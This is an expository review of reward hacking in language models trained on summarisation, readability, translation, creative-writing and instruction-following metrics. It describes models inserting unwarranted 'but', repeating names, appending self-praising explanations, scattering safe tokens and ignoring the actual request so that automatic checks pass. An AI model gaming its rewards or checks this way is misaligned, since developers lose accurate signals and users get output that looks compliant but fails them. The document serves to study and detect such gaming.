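After Chan and colleagues applied the abstractiveness limit, the model often lowered the density by inserting "but" into a copied fragment, even where there was no contrast. They don't count the insertions or give an example, and they don't specify which of the two models was responsible, on which dataset or at which requested level. "Often" might mean one summary in twenty or most of them, so the observation is good evidence that the behaviour occurs but little evidence of how common it is.

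The penalty helps to explain the behaviour. Suppose the user asks for medium abstractiveness and the model might write any of three summaries, whose scores are invented here for illustration. A straight copy has a BERTScore of 0.40 but is one level off, so it receives a penalty of $\lambda/3$. The same copy with "but" inserted reaches the medium level and scores 0.39, because one extra word hardly changes the match with the reference. A genuine paraphrase also reaches the medium level but scores 0.35, because its wording is further from the reference.

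The straight copy scores highest when the multiplier is below 0.03, and the copy with "but" scores highest when it is above 0.03. No multiplier puts the paraphrase first, because the paraphrase and the copy with "but" both comply and incur no penalty, so only BERTScore separates them. A larger multiplier makes it more important to comply but doesn't affect how the model complies. The paraphrase would win only if it matched the reference better than the copy with "but" did, which will sometimes happen, particularly when the reference is itself abstractive.

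A related exploit appeared when the same team tried to control which people, places and organisations a summary covers. They blanked out each name in the reference summary to make a fill-in-the-gap question. A second model tried to answer these questions using only the generated summary, and a constraint required it to score at least 0.9 out of 1. The summariser began to repeat the requested names within a single sentence. According to Chan and colleagues, repetition made the question-answering model more likely to pick a requested name as its answer. A limit on repeated three-word sequences was already in place, but it did not prevent this because most names are only one or two words long. The paper does not report how often this happened either.

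The name limit has a nonzero threshold, so its multiplier could fall whenever the score exceeded 0.9. But the finished models scored about 0.30 and 0.36 on test articles. If training scores were similar, the pressure to raise the score would have grown almost continuously.

The team responded to both exploits by adding limits on unwarranted uses of "but" and on repeated names. The published results appear to come from models trained with those limits, and there are no results without them for comparison.

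### How far compliance rose

Chan and colleagues tested abstractiveness control on two sets of news articles, CNN/Daily Mail and Newsroom-b. Newsroom-b consists of *Washington Post*, *Guardian* and *New York Times* articles, which they took from the Newsroom dataset because the three levels of abstractiveness are more evenly represented there. They requested each level for every test article and recorded the compliance rate, the percentage of summaries that matched the requested level. The table gives this rate after imitation alone and after constrained training.

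| Level requested | Newsroom-b, pointer-generator | Newsroom-b, DistilGPT2 | CNN/Daily Mail, pointer-generator | CNN/Daily Mail, DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.36 → 99.72 | 99.17 → 99.72 | 99.85 → 100.00 | 99.90 → 99.56 |
| Medium | 8.49 → 97.65 | 0.47 → 72.48 | 1.42 → 75.10 | 1.93 → 62.60 |
| High | 26.03 → 98.88 | 0.37 → 87.09 | 0.21 → 48.62 | 0.01 → 1.94 |

On Newsroom-b, the control barely worked until constrained training was added, after which it nearly always worked. On CNN/Daily Mail, the training helped much less at the high level, and it hardly helped DistilGPT2 at all.

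Chan and colleagues attribute this to the reference summaries. Only 4.56 per cent of the CNN/Daily Mail training references (about 13,000) are highly abstractive, against 28.52 per cent (about 85,000) in Newsroom-b. The model therefore has few abstractive summaries to imitate in the first stage of training, and reinforcement learning in the second stage can only strengthen what the model already produces occasionally.

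The references can't be the whole explanation, because the pointer-generator network learned from the same ones and still reached 48.62 per cent. Chan and colleagues suggest, when discussing length control, that large-scale pre-training makes DistilGPT2 harder to adapt to a specific requirement. They also froze its bottom four layers during this stage, so fewer of its parameters could change.

Inserting "but" can't fully explain these compliance rates. Under the density formula, a long summary copied entirely from the article would just reach the medium level if one new word were inserted after every four copied words. Inserting one after every two would still fall slightly short of the high level. Such text would be unreadable, but raters found the summaries fluent. The models must therefore have also done something else, such as replacing words or reordering, omitting or inventing material.

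The automatic quality scores are mixed. For high abstractiveness on Newsroom-b, constrained training raised the pointer-generator's BERTScore from 17.67 to 22.78, but a rise was to be expected because BERTScore was the reward. Most of this gain did not carry over to MoverScore, a similar measure that was not part of the reward, which rose only from 7.45 to 7.67. DistilGPT2 improved on both measures, from 22.30 to 25.75 on BERTScore and from 11.16 to 13.18 on MoverScore.

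### What human judges saw

Postgraduate students judged the summaries of 100 articles from each dataset. For each article, they saw three summaries by the same model, one for each level, in random order, and ranked them by abstractiveness. Three students judged each sample.

On Newsroom-b, the average ranking matched the requested order exactly for 84 per cent of articles with the pointer-generator network and 86 per cent with DistilGPT2. On CNN/Daily Mail, the figure was 66 per cent for both. Random ordering would match exactly about 17 per cent of the time. The judges ranked the high-level summary above the low-level one in 92 to 98 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also agreed well with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85 on one dataset and 0.72 on the other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

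Some of the control was real, since a user who asked for a more abstractive summary usually got one that people recognised as more abstractive. On CNN/Daily Mail, only 1.94 per cent of DistilGPT2's summaries met the target for high abstractiveness, yet the judges ranked 66 per cent of the groups exactly as requested, so the model was shifting its summaries in the right direction even when it missed the target. These rankings are limited evidence of good paraphrase, however, because a summary can look less like its source through skilful rewording, small edits or invention.

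The students also rated individual summaries from Newsroom-b. They scored fluency and relevance from 1 to 5 and said whether each summary was faithful (consistent with the facts in the article).

| Level requested | Model | Fluency | Relevance | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Pointer-generator | 4.79 | 3.43 | 98% |
| Low | DistilGPT2 | 4.75 | 3.34 | 96% |
| Medium | Pointer-generator | 4.52 | 2.34 | 58% |
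| Medium | DistilGPT2 | 4.57 | 3.14 | 66% |
| High | Pointer-generator | 4.47 | 2.00 | 52% |
| High | DistilGPT2 | 4.60 | 2.99 | 66% |

Between the low and high levels, faithfulness fell by 46 percentage points for the pointer-generator network and by 30 for DistilGPT2. Nearly all of that fall occurred between the low and medium levels. With 100 summaries in each row, a figure near 50 per cent is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The drop from the low level is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 58 and 52 per cent could easily be. The judges agreed less here, with an alpha of 0.40 for faithfulness and 0.37 for relevance.

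The abstractive summaries were almost as fluent as the copied ones, even though a third to a half of the abstractive ones contained a factual error. At the high level, the pointer-generator network complied more often than the other model (98.88 per cent against 87.09) but produced worse summaries, with an average relevance of only 2 out of 5.

One example in the paper is a news story about Manchester United announcing a ten-year kit deal with Adidas worth at least £750 million. Chan and colleagues print DistilGPT2's summary at each of the three levels, and none contains the word "but". The low-level summary is accurate and almost identical to the reference. The medium one is garbled and ends with a "£750m club record signing", which sounds like the purchase of a player. The high-level one says the club is still "hoping to secure" a deal that it had already announced.

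### How much accuracy would honest paraphrase cost?

Copying is a safe way to be accurate, so a model that copies less makes more mistakes even when it isn't exploiting anything. The fall in faithfulness may therefore not be due to gaming. *FEQA* found that factual errors became more frequent as models wrote more abstractive sentences. Chan and colleagues similarly explain their own ratings by saying that paraphrasing is harder than copying.

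*Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* provides the most useful comparison of scale. It tests its copying penalty, and a matching reward for copying, on BART, a stronger summariser than either of Chan and colleagues' models. Neither the penalty nor the reward involves further training, so the model could not learn a habit like inserting "but". The paper uses separate versions of BART trained on three datasets and reports human judgements on 600 summaries for every setting. Each cell in the table gives the average density, followed by the share of sampled sentences that the judges found factual.

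| Training data | Copying rewarded | No adjustment | Moderate penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 28.9; 94.8% | 15.4; 91.2% | 4.6; 87.0% | 2.2; 76.7% |
| Multi-News (800-word inputs) | 20.7; 82.2% | 13.4; 73.5% | 4.3; 68.5% | 2.0; 53.5% |
| XSum | 3.0; 51.7% | 2.4; 45.3% | 2.2; 43.7% | 1.9; 40.7% |

XSum is a set of BBC articles in which the first sentence serves as the summary. Accuracy fell in every row as density fell. From the first column to the last, it dropped 18 points for CNN/Daily Mail, 29 for Multi-News and 11 for XSum, where density was already low. Accuracy also differed greatly between rows at similar densities. At a density of about 2, the share of factual sentences ranged from roughly 41 to 77 per cent, depending on the model's training data.

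All the densities in the last column fall within Chan and colleagues' medium level. At that level, DistilGPT2 had lost 30 points of faithfulness and the pointer-generator network 40. These losses appear larger than BART's, but the judges of BART's summaries assessed only one sentence from each, while Chan and colleagues' judges assessed whole summaries, which is a stricter test. If a summary has two sentences and errors occur independently in each, the CNN/Daily Mail figures of 91.2 and 76.7 per cent for single sentences would become 83 and 59 per cent for whole summaries, a fall of 24 points. With three sentences, the fall would be 31 points.

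So from this comparison, we would expect less copying alone to cause a loss of around 30 points, which is about what DistilGPT2 lost. The pointer-generator network lost more, but it was also the weaker model, with no pre-training, and its relevance scores fell sharply too, so its general weakness could account for the extra loss. The ban on unwarranted uses of "but" probably applied to all of these summaries too. The ratings don't show whether gaming caused the errors.

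The BART figures are an imperfect measure of genuine paraphrase, because a penalty on long copied runs can favour a trivial substitution when the model generates a summary, just as it can during training. Even under the strong penalty, 67.4 per cent of the words in the CNN/Daily Mail summaries matched the article in their original order.

A cleaner comparison would have no density target. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) came close to this. They sorted training examples into four groups by how much of the reference summary's vocabulary came from the article, then trained a separate copy of BART to imitate the references in each group, without a numerical target. On Gigaword, a dataset of news headlines, human judges rated 89.2 per cent of outputs faithful for the model trained on the most extractive references, compared with 71.8 per cent for the model trained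 on the most abstractive ones.

They repeated the test on Wikihow, a collection of how-to instructions, where faithfulness appears to have fallen by about 9 points, from 90.2 to 81.3 per cent. The paper's main table seems to show a fall from 91.1 to 67.8 per cent, but its coverage and faithfulness columns for Wikihow appear to be swapped, since two later tables give the baseline model's figures the other way round. The outputs are single sentences, so a fall of 9 to 17 points is again not directly comparable with the falls for whole summaries.

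Ladhak and colleagues also tested whether the loss is unavoidable. For each article, they used the human judgements to pick the most abstractive summary that was still faithful from the outputs of all four models. On Gigaword, the chosen summaries were 98 per cent faithful with 63.6 per cent coverage, while those from an ordinary model trained on all the data were 83.3 per cent faithful with 76.1 per cent coverage. The four candidates usually included a summary that was both more abstractive and more accurate.

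Picking it out automatically was much harder. When a trained classifier made the choice instead of people, coverage fell to about the same level, 64.6 per cent, but faithfulness rose only to 84.2. Still, this method took faithfulness into account directly, while Chan and colleagues' abstractiveness training relied only on BERTScore to prevent false statements, and BERTScore can stay high when one wrong word changes the meaning.

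## How other targets are met cheaply: overlap, length, readability and learned scores

The summariser that inserted "but" exploited a gap between what density counts and what its users wanted. Other measures have similar gaps, and one can often predict the exploit from the formula by working out what it counts and finding the smallest edit that changes the count. Most of the controlled studies date from 2017 to 2024 and used models far weaker than current ones, so they are out of date as a record of what models do. But developers still use many of the measures, and cases from 2025 and 2026 follow the same pattern.

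### Overlap with a reference summary

Paulus and colleagues tested whether more overlap with the reference meant better summaries. They compared models trained by imitation, by reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward, and by a mixture of both. For 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
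|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement on ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE had the highest ROUGE scores and the lowest human ratings. Its most common fault was a string of short, incomplete sentences towards the end of a summary. One summary about the racing driver Jenson Button begins with two sound sentences, continues with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and ends with the single words "In" and "And". That summary had a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00, while the readable summary from the model with mixed training scored 44.00.

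A short calculation suggests why such scraps pay. (It is not in the paper.) In its simplest form, the score is

$$F = \frac{2m}{c + r}$$

where $m$ is the number of matching words, $c$ the length of the summary and $r$ the length of the reference. Suppose the model adds one more word, which has a probability $p$ of matching. On average the score rises if

$$\frac{m + p}{c + r + 1} > \frac{m}{c + r}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{F}{2}$$

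When a summary's ROUGE score is about 0.39, adding any word with a better than one-in-five chance of matching the reference raises the expected score. Common words can be that likely to match, though for ROUGE-L they must also match in the right order. The formula does not penalise stopping a sentence after two words.

When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of adjacent words, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly. The same reasoning may explain this. ROUGE-2 scores are much lower, at around 0.16, so an extra pair needs only about an 8 per cent chance of matching to raise the score.

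Mixing in the imitation loss lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.3 points but gave the best human ratings of the three. The imitation loss rewards text that a human could plausibly have written next, so it discourages ending a summary with "And."

According to Gehrmann's *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), researchers next combined imitation with reinforcement learning, as Paulus and colleagues had, or wrote extra reward functions by hand. They then moved to metrics that compare meaning rather than exact words. These greatly reduced the output of disfluent, high-scoring text but did not end the problem. The summariser that inserted "but" had BERTScore, one of these newer metrics, as its reward.

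### Human approval

Another response is to give up on overlap and reward whatever people prefer. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, did this with a version of GPT-2 that had 774 million parameters. Paid labellers saw four summaries of a text and picked the best. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices by giving each summary a score, and reinforcement learning then trained the summariser to raise that score. To stop it drifting into nonsense, they subtracted a penalty:

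$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for summary $y$ of text $x$, $\pi$ is the probability of the summary under the model being trained, and $\rho$ is its probability under the original model. The penalty is large for text that the original model would almost never write. This is a KL penalty, which most later work of this kind also uses.

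Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers on 60,000 human choices and got what they call "smart copiers". The summarisers copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time on one dataset and 98 per cent on the other, varying which ones they took to skip irrelevant openings. When the researchers started from a model already trained to imitate reference summaries, the figures were only 6 and 30 per cent.

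This exploit is the opposite of inserting "but". A low-density target penalises long copied runs, whereas here they were the safest thing to write. Ziegler and colleagues had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers also suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, in which case those labellers were rewarding the copying itself.

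Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the summaries were for. They are accurate extracts, so they fall short only if the user also wanted the article reworded. The labellers preferred the copied summaries to the human-written references, but not to the article's first three sentences, which anyone can extract without training a model.

Ziegler and colleagues point out that ratings from the same labellers show only that the model has fitted their judgements, so more of these ratings would not have established whether those judgements capture what matters. The judgements were also noisy. On one of the summarisation datasets, the researchers agreed with the labellers' choice of the best of four summaries 46 per cent of the time, and with one another about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing.

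In the best-known successor, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers compared two summaries of a Reddit post at a time, a reward model learned from their choices, and a summariser was trained against the reward model. The developers could then repeat the cycle with comparisons of the new model's output, so that people could mark down a bad habit after it appeared. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) reports that the work began from the view that ROUGE and the references are both rough proxies for quality, and that judges preferred the resulting summaries to the references 61 per cent of the time. The smart copiers had also beaten human references, so we can't tell from this kind of preference how a summariser produced the summaries that judges preferred.

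### Readability formulas

A readability formula estimates how hard a text is to read. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, one of the best known, gives the answer as a US school grade, so lower is easier:

$$\text{Grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Researchers fitted the Flesch-Kincaid formula in 1975 to the reading scores of 531 US Navy personnel. Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021) point out in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric* that people wrote all the passages in that study, and that the formula assumes the text is mostly free of errors.

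The twenty-word sentence about the flood near Alford has 29 syllables, which gives a grade of 9.32. If a full stop replaces the semicolon in the middle, the average sentence has 10 words and the grade drops to 5.42. That edit is harmless and may even help. But the grade drops by the same amount if the full stop goes after "lower" instead, leaving "forty homes in the lower. Town lay underwater by noon." The formula counts sentences but doesn't check whether they end in sensible places.

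Tanprasert and Kauchak made edits of this sort to the output of five text simplification systems. They picked sentences at random and inserted a full stop at a random point, replaced the longest word with "the", or did both. The table gives the results for one system, Dress-Ls, after they edited every sentence. BLEU measures overlap with a human simplification. SARI also uses the original sentence to score what the system added, kept and deleted.

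| Edit to every sentence | Grade level | BLEU | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02 | 0.237 | 0.363 |
| Longest word becomes "the" | 3.62 | 0.205 | 0.362 |
| Full stop at a random point | 1.42 | 0.195 | 0.361 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.171 | 0.360 |

By this measure, a five-year-old could read the mangled text in the last row. Its BLEU score drops somewhat and its SARI score hardly changes. Even a few edits can change a ranking. For example, Dress-Ls led on BLEU and SARI but not on grade level, and adding random full stops to a tenth of its sentences put it first on all three.

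The simple edit of inserting "the" had little effect, because it lowers the average number of syllables per word but also lengthens the sentence. In the flood sentence, it would raise the grade slightly, from 9.32 to 9.46.

These were edits to finished text, and no system had learned to make them. In *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, Wang, Sterman and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, to rewrite scientific abstracts for people without a college degree. In pilot runs, the only reward was such a formula, the Automated Readability Index, which resembles Flesch-Kincaid but counts characters per word instead of syllables. The model often reduced the abstracts to very brief summaries, sometimes a single sentence.

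The index is built from averages, so one short sentence can score as well as ten, and leaving out a difficult finding doesn't lower the score. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues replaced the index with two separate rewards, one for short sentences and one for common words. They judged how common a word was by its frequency in English Wikipedia, so "big" scored higher than "colossal". Separating the rewards let them keep the weight on sentence length low.

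The published comparison uses a version of the index-trained model from before its training became unstable. Its output had a grade of 12.6 and that of the best model with separate rewards had 12.5, compared with 15.5 for a model trained only by imitation. The index-trained model cut its average sentence from 20.6 words to 16.4, while its words were not significantly more common. The model with separate rewards averaged 17.7 words a sentence and used words about 1.6 times as common as before. A user who compared only the grades would have judged the two models equally good.

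The guard did not stop every exploit. Some abstracts from the models with separate rewards ended in phrases such as "All rights reserved." or "(show more)". Adding "All rights reserved." to an abstract of eight twenty-word sentences lowers the average sentence length from 20 words to 18.1, which alone lowers the Flesch-Kincaid grade by about 0.7.

These endings became more frequent as training went on. With a higher weight on sentence length, they appeared within the first few hundred steps. Wang and colleagues added another reward to discourage them, which had limited success, and chose the version of each model from just before its output began to deteriorate. They read only 5 per cent of the outputs closely and found no factual errors in those.

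A target range can be as much of a problem as a target to minimise. Ribeiro, Bansal and Dreyer (2023), in *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels*, let the user request a score on Flesch Reading Ease, an older relative of Flesch-Kincaid on which higher means easier. Their reward is 1 for hitting the requested score $\hat{r}$ and falls away on both sides:

$$R = \exp\left(-\frac{(r - \hat{r})^2}{2 \times 10^2}\right)$$

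where $r$ is the summary's actual score. A miss of 10 points earns 0.61 and a miss of 20 earns 0.14. The reward contains nothing about content, though training started from a model that could already summarise.

The table shows results for the easiest reading level, a score of 90, meant for eleven-year-olds. "Lookahead" uses no reinforcement learning. At each word, the program estimates how readable the finished summary would be and favours words that lead towards the target. The human ratings start at 25 and, like chess ratings, rise with each comparison won and fall with each one lost.

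| Method | Formula score | Human rating, readability | Human rating, informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 67.6 | 33.4 | 21.2 |
| Instruction and reinforcement learning | 77.8 | 34.7 | 7.9 |
| Instruction and lookahead | 83.2 | 30.4 | 16.3 |

Reinforcement learning brought the formula score ten points closer to the target. Readers saw little or no gain in readability (the difference of 1.3 is smaller than the uncertainty of either rating) and found the summaries far less informative. Lookahead came closest to the target, but readers rated its summaries slightly less readable than those from the plain instruction. A summary for a child should probably contain less detail, and Ribeiro and colleagues do not call any of this gaming, but they warn that rewarding readability alone risks degenerate solutions. When they combined readability with a score for agreement with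 the source article, the lookahead summaries did better on a factuality check but followed the requested readability level less closely.

### Learned scores and three ways they go wrong

A formula has a fixed blind spot that anyone can look up. A learned score, by contrast, comes from a model trained on human judgements of text, so nobody knows in advance what it has picked up. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, trace the trouble to three causes:

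- Annotation noise: the people who labelled the training data made the same mistake on a whole group of examples.
- Natural spurious correlation: some irrelevant feature happens to go with good text in the training data, although all the labels are correct.
- Uncovered cases: the training data contains no examples of a certain kind, so the score for that kind of text is arbitrary.

Pang and colleagues studied each cause separately using Sudoku, where a program can check whether a grid is valid. They gave a generator the first part of a grid to complete and rewarded it using a classifier's estimate of whether the completed grid was valid. In each experiment, they planted a different flaw in the classifier's training data.

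| Cause | Flaw in the training data | Classifier's test accuracy | Result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation noise | 500 of a million grids were invalid but had the label "valid", and only these ended in 7 | 99.3% | About 85% of grids ended in 7; under 15% were valid |
| Natural spurious correlation | 99.9% of the invalid grids had a repeated number among the last nine | 99.9% | The generator avoided such repeats, but 92.8% of its repeat-free grids were wrong |
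| Uncovered cases | Every grid ended in 1 | 96.5% | Under 10% of grids were valid |

In the annotation noise experiment, the average reward rose above 0.8, so the classifier rated most of the grids as valid although nearly all were invalid. Simple imitation of the same flawed data produced valid grids 74.7 per cent of the time. With reinforcement learning, a mislabelling rate of 0.05 per cent led to a failure rate above 85 per cent, because the generator produced more and more of the grids that the classifier got wrong.

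High test accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a score is safe to train on. A test set resembles the data the classifier learned from, whereas a generator in training moves away from that data towards whatever scores well. In the uncovered cases experiment, the classifier accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, as its training data did, but it accepted 659 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in other digits.

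Pang and colleagues' result on annotation noise comes only from Sudoku, which is very different from summarisation. For the other two causes, they also have results on real text.

#### Ellipses in translation

Researchers trained a model on errors marked by expert annotators to predict whether each word in a Chinese-to-English translation was free of error. They then used its predictions as the reward for a translation system. The annotators had found no error in 98.3 per cent of ellipses ("..."), which are hard to get wrong. During training, the system came to use ellipses in more than three-quarters of its translations. Quality did not improve, as the BLEU score was 23.1 with imitation alone and never exceeded 21.0 with the new reward.

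The total reward was the sum of the individual word scores, so each ellipsis added almost a full point. The ellipsis was in effect a safe word for the translation system, as "but" was for breaking up copied text. In another run, the safe word was "conduct", which had no error marked in about 95 per cent of its occurrences in the training data. One translation included the statement that 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" about a virus. In a third run, the system favoured "in accordance with", and Pang and colleagues suspect that suppressing one such token would lead the system to favour others.

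#### Summaries of two tokens

In the AgreeSum task, a system must summarise several articles in a way that is faithful to all of them. The reward came from a classifier that was trained on human judgements of faithfulness and was 79 per cent accurate. More than 90 per cent of the resulting summaries had at most two tokens (words or parts of words).

Pang and colleagues attribute this to a gap in the classifier's training data, where the shortest summary had seven tokens. That may explain why training went this way, but even a perfect measure of faithfulness would give full marks to a summary with almost no content, because it would contain nothing false. The target was incomplete as well as badly measured, and it needed a second requirement for how much of the articles the summary should cover.

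#### Repetition under BLEURT

BLEURT is a metric trained on expert ratings of translations. Only 58 of those 247,157 translations were highly repetitive, with repeats making up more than 40 per cent of their three-word sequences. Training a German-to-English system on BLEURT raised the system's BLEURT score from 63.9 to 65.5, an apparent improvement.

Pang and colleagues found that translations of the longest source texts, those of more than 180 tokens, became more repetitive as the BLEURT score rose. Among translations produced during training, highly repetitive ones averaged 42.7 on BLEURT and those with little repetition 42.3, so repetition carried no penalty. A strong KL penalty did not solve the problem. Chan and colleagues found a related problem when their summariser repeated requested names to pass a check by a question-answering model.

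The generators in these experiments were small, and Pang and colleagues say they aimed to show that such failures exist, not how common they are. They tuned the Sudoku runs for the highest reward, which makes gaming more likely. However, the lesson about accuracy has also held for a much larger model.

### Padding in creative writing

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter language model to write essays, messages and other creative pieces in Chinese. One version was trained with a scalar reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score on its own. This version learned to append explanations of how well its answer met the user's request, whether or not it did. The table compares this version with one trained with a pairwise reward model, which compares two answers and writes a critique before scoring them, and with a model trained by imitation.

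| Training | Average length of answer | Average length of self-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward | 1,872 | 417 |
| Pairwise reward | 1,292 | 58 |
| Imitation | 1,251 | 125 |

Self-explanation took up about 22 per cent of the text with the scalar reward, 10 per cent with imitation and under 5 per cent with the pairwise reward, though the paper does not give the unit of length. The answers were also longer even without the explanations, which fits the common finding that reward models score longer text higher.

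The scalar reward model was more accurate than the pairwise model on every test that Jia and colleagues report. On cultural and creative writing, for example, it picked the answer people preferred 64.7 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent for the pairwise model. Training on the scalar model still gave worse results, despite its higher accuracy on ordinary answers, much as in the Sudoku experiments. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the two versions also used different reinforcement learning algorithms.

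Outside benchmarks can fail in the same way as a reward. The version trained with the scalar reward sometimes produced gibberish early in training, yet it scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, a public benchmark. That was the highest score of any model in the paper, and the pairwise version scored 8.29. A scoring model that Jia and colleagues had trained on their own human judgements rated the scalar version lower, at 2.83 against 3.84 for the pairwise version.

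People saw a smaller difference when both versions started from a model that could already write well. In 166 comparisons, they preferred the pairwise version 28 times and the scalar version 18 times, and called the other 120 ties. Earlier training in good writing seems to limit padding, as it limited copying in the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues.

### User summaries that narrow to a prediction

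The most recent case is also the closest to summarisation. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that condenses LinkedIn's data about a member, such as their profile, searches and job applications, into a short text for other programs to use. A small language model writes the summary. A larger one predicts from the summary and a job advertisement whether the member applied for that job. The idea is that a good summary should contain enough information to make this prediction possible.

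They tried two rewards for this prediction. The simple one is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The other also depends on confidence:

$$R = \pm\big(\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})\big)$$

with a plus sign if the member applied and a minus sign if not. If a summary raises the probability of a correct "yes" from 0.90 to 0.99, the simple reward stays at 1, but the confidence reward more than doubles, from 2.2 to 4.6. There is always something to gain from making the reader surer.

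With the confidence reward, the summaries focused on the member's recent job-seeking and neglected the other sources. One example contains little about the person's skills and calls the member's relevance to certain kinds of job "extremely high, making them the top priority", which is addressed to the predictor and doesn't describe the person. A language model acting as judge gave these summaries 84.7 per cent for accuracy and 75 for conciseness, compared with 89.5 and 94 with the simple reward. Its coverage score, meant to measure how many of the sources a summary reflects, was almost the same (80.1 compared with 80.7), although the main complaint was that the summaries neglected sources.

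The limits on the reward may have made matters worse, though Arora and colleagues do not discuss this. To keep training stable, they restricted the confidence reward to between −4 and 6, and half of the training examples were jobs the member had applied for. A summary that produced a near-certain "yes" for every job would therefore score 6 half the time and −4 the other half, for an average of 1, while an honest "don't know" would score 0.

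Two further exploits came up, and both have simple guards:

- The summaries grew rapidly, since a longer text is likelier to contain something that helps the prediction. Asking for two or three sentences in the prompt slowed the growth but did not stop it. A penalty of 0.00001 times the square of the excess over 150 tokens held the length at about 150. That penalty is tiny for a slight excess but reaches 0.1 at 250 tokens and 0.9 at 450, nearly the whole value of a correct prediction.
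- Some summaries ended with a ranked list of jobs the member might like, which the source material did not always support. The list always came as a new paragraph, so a reward of −1 for any output with more than one paragraph got rid of it.

The paragraph rule works because the unwanted list happened to have a recognisable format, and it would miss the same list written as a sentence. Arora and colleagues also see a possible use for these lists, and discouraged them mainly because they couldn't check the rankings for every member. The summaries were useful with the simple reward and the guards in place. In a two-week live test, job applications rose by 1.2 per cent compared with a system that used hand-crafted features.

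### What to look for first

The table pairs each measure with an easy change, taken from the cases above, that raised or satisfied it. The warning signs are partly inferred and were chosen because a reader or a short script could spot them early.

| Measure | Cheap change | First warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | Tack on common words and broken phrases; write to the length limit | The last sentences stop making sense |
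| Human choice of the best summary | Copy whole sentences | Density climbs, and the first three sentences of the article do just as well |
| Readability formula | Add full stops or stock endings; leave out content | Sentences get shorter while the words stay just as hard |
| Learned score for each word | Scatter safe words or punctuation | One word or mark turns up in far more outputs than before |
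| Faithfulness classifier | Say almost nothing | Typical length falls sharply |
| BLEURT | Repeat phrases in long texts | The share of repeated three-word sequences rises |
| Scalar reward for good writing | Write more, and praise the answer | Closing paragraphs discuss the answer itself |
| Confidence of a prediction made from the summary | Dwell on the most decisive facts and assert the conclusion | The summary addresses the predictor, and one source crowds out the rest |

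## When language models satisfy the checker and neglect the request

A user can include rules in a prompt to a large language model, such as writing at least 300 words, using four given keywords and avoiding commas. A short program can then check whether the response follows these rules. They seem safer than a learned score because anyone can read exactly what the program checks, but the program does not check whether the response answers the user's question.

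### How a checker becomes a reward

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built IFBench, a benchmark of 58 such rules. Each rule comes with a Python function that decides whether a response obeys it. They also used functions of this kind, for a separate set of rules, to train models. They took ordinary instructions, attached one or more rules to each, let the model write 16 responses per prompt and ran the functions on every response. Reinforcement learning then made the passing responses more likely. In its simplest form, the reward is the share of the $n$ rules that response $y$ obeys:

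$$r_{\text{ver}}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(y)$$

where $v_i(y)$ is 1 if the response obeys rule $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The request itself appears nowhere in the formula.

A language model can even write the checking functions. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a model picks out rules of a few permitted types from a prompt, such as word counts or required endings, and turns them into Python functions. The system runs each new function once and, if it crashes or takes too long, asks for new code up to three times. This catches code that doesn't run properly, but it would miss a function that runs and counts the wrong thing.

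Pyatkin and colleagues give an example in which the prompt is a word problem about a flower shop that wants to maximise its profit. The rules require at least 972 words, at least six highlighted passages, five uses of "interview", and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The trained model responds by repeating only those five words in bold. A proper answer needs two numbers (by hand calculation, a price cut of 19.6 yuan and a profit of 10,404 yuan), but no rule checks for either.

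Another IFBench rule requires a minimum number of different coordinating conjunctions, such as "but". The summariser that Chan and colleagues trained would have done fairly well on this rule.

Training on the checkers raised the IFBench compliance rate of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 25.5 to 44.6 per cent, but lowered its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answers, from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues then added a learned score for the whole response. If a response had a positive score from the checkers, it gained 1 when its learned score was above a cut-off and lost 0.5 otherwise. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but IFBench compliance reached only 30 per cent, so most of the gain in compliance was lost.

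### Scoring the rules and the answer separately

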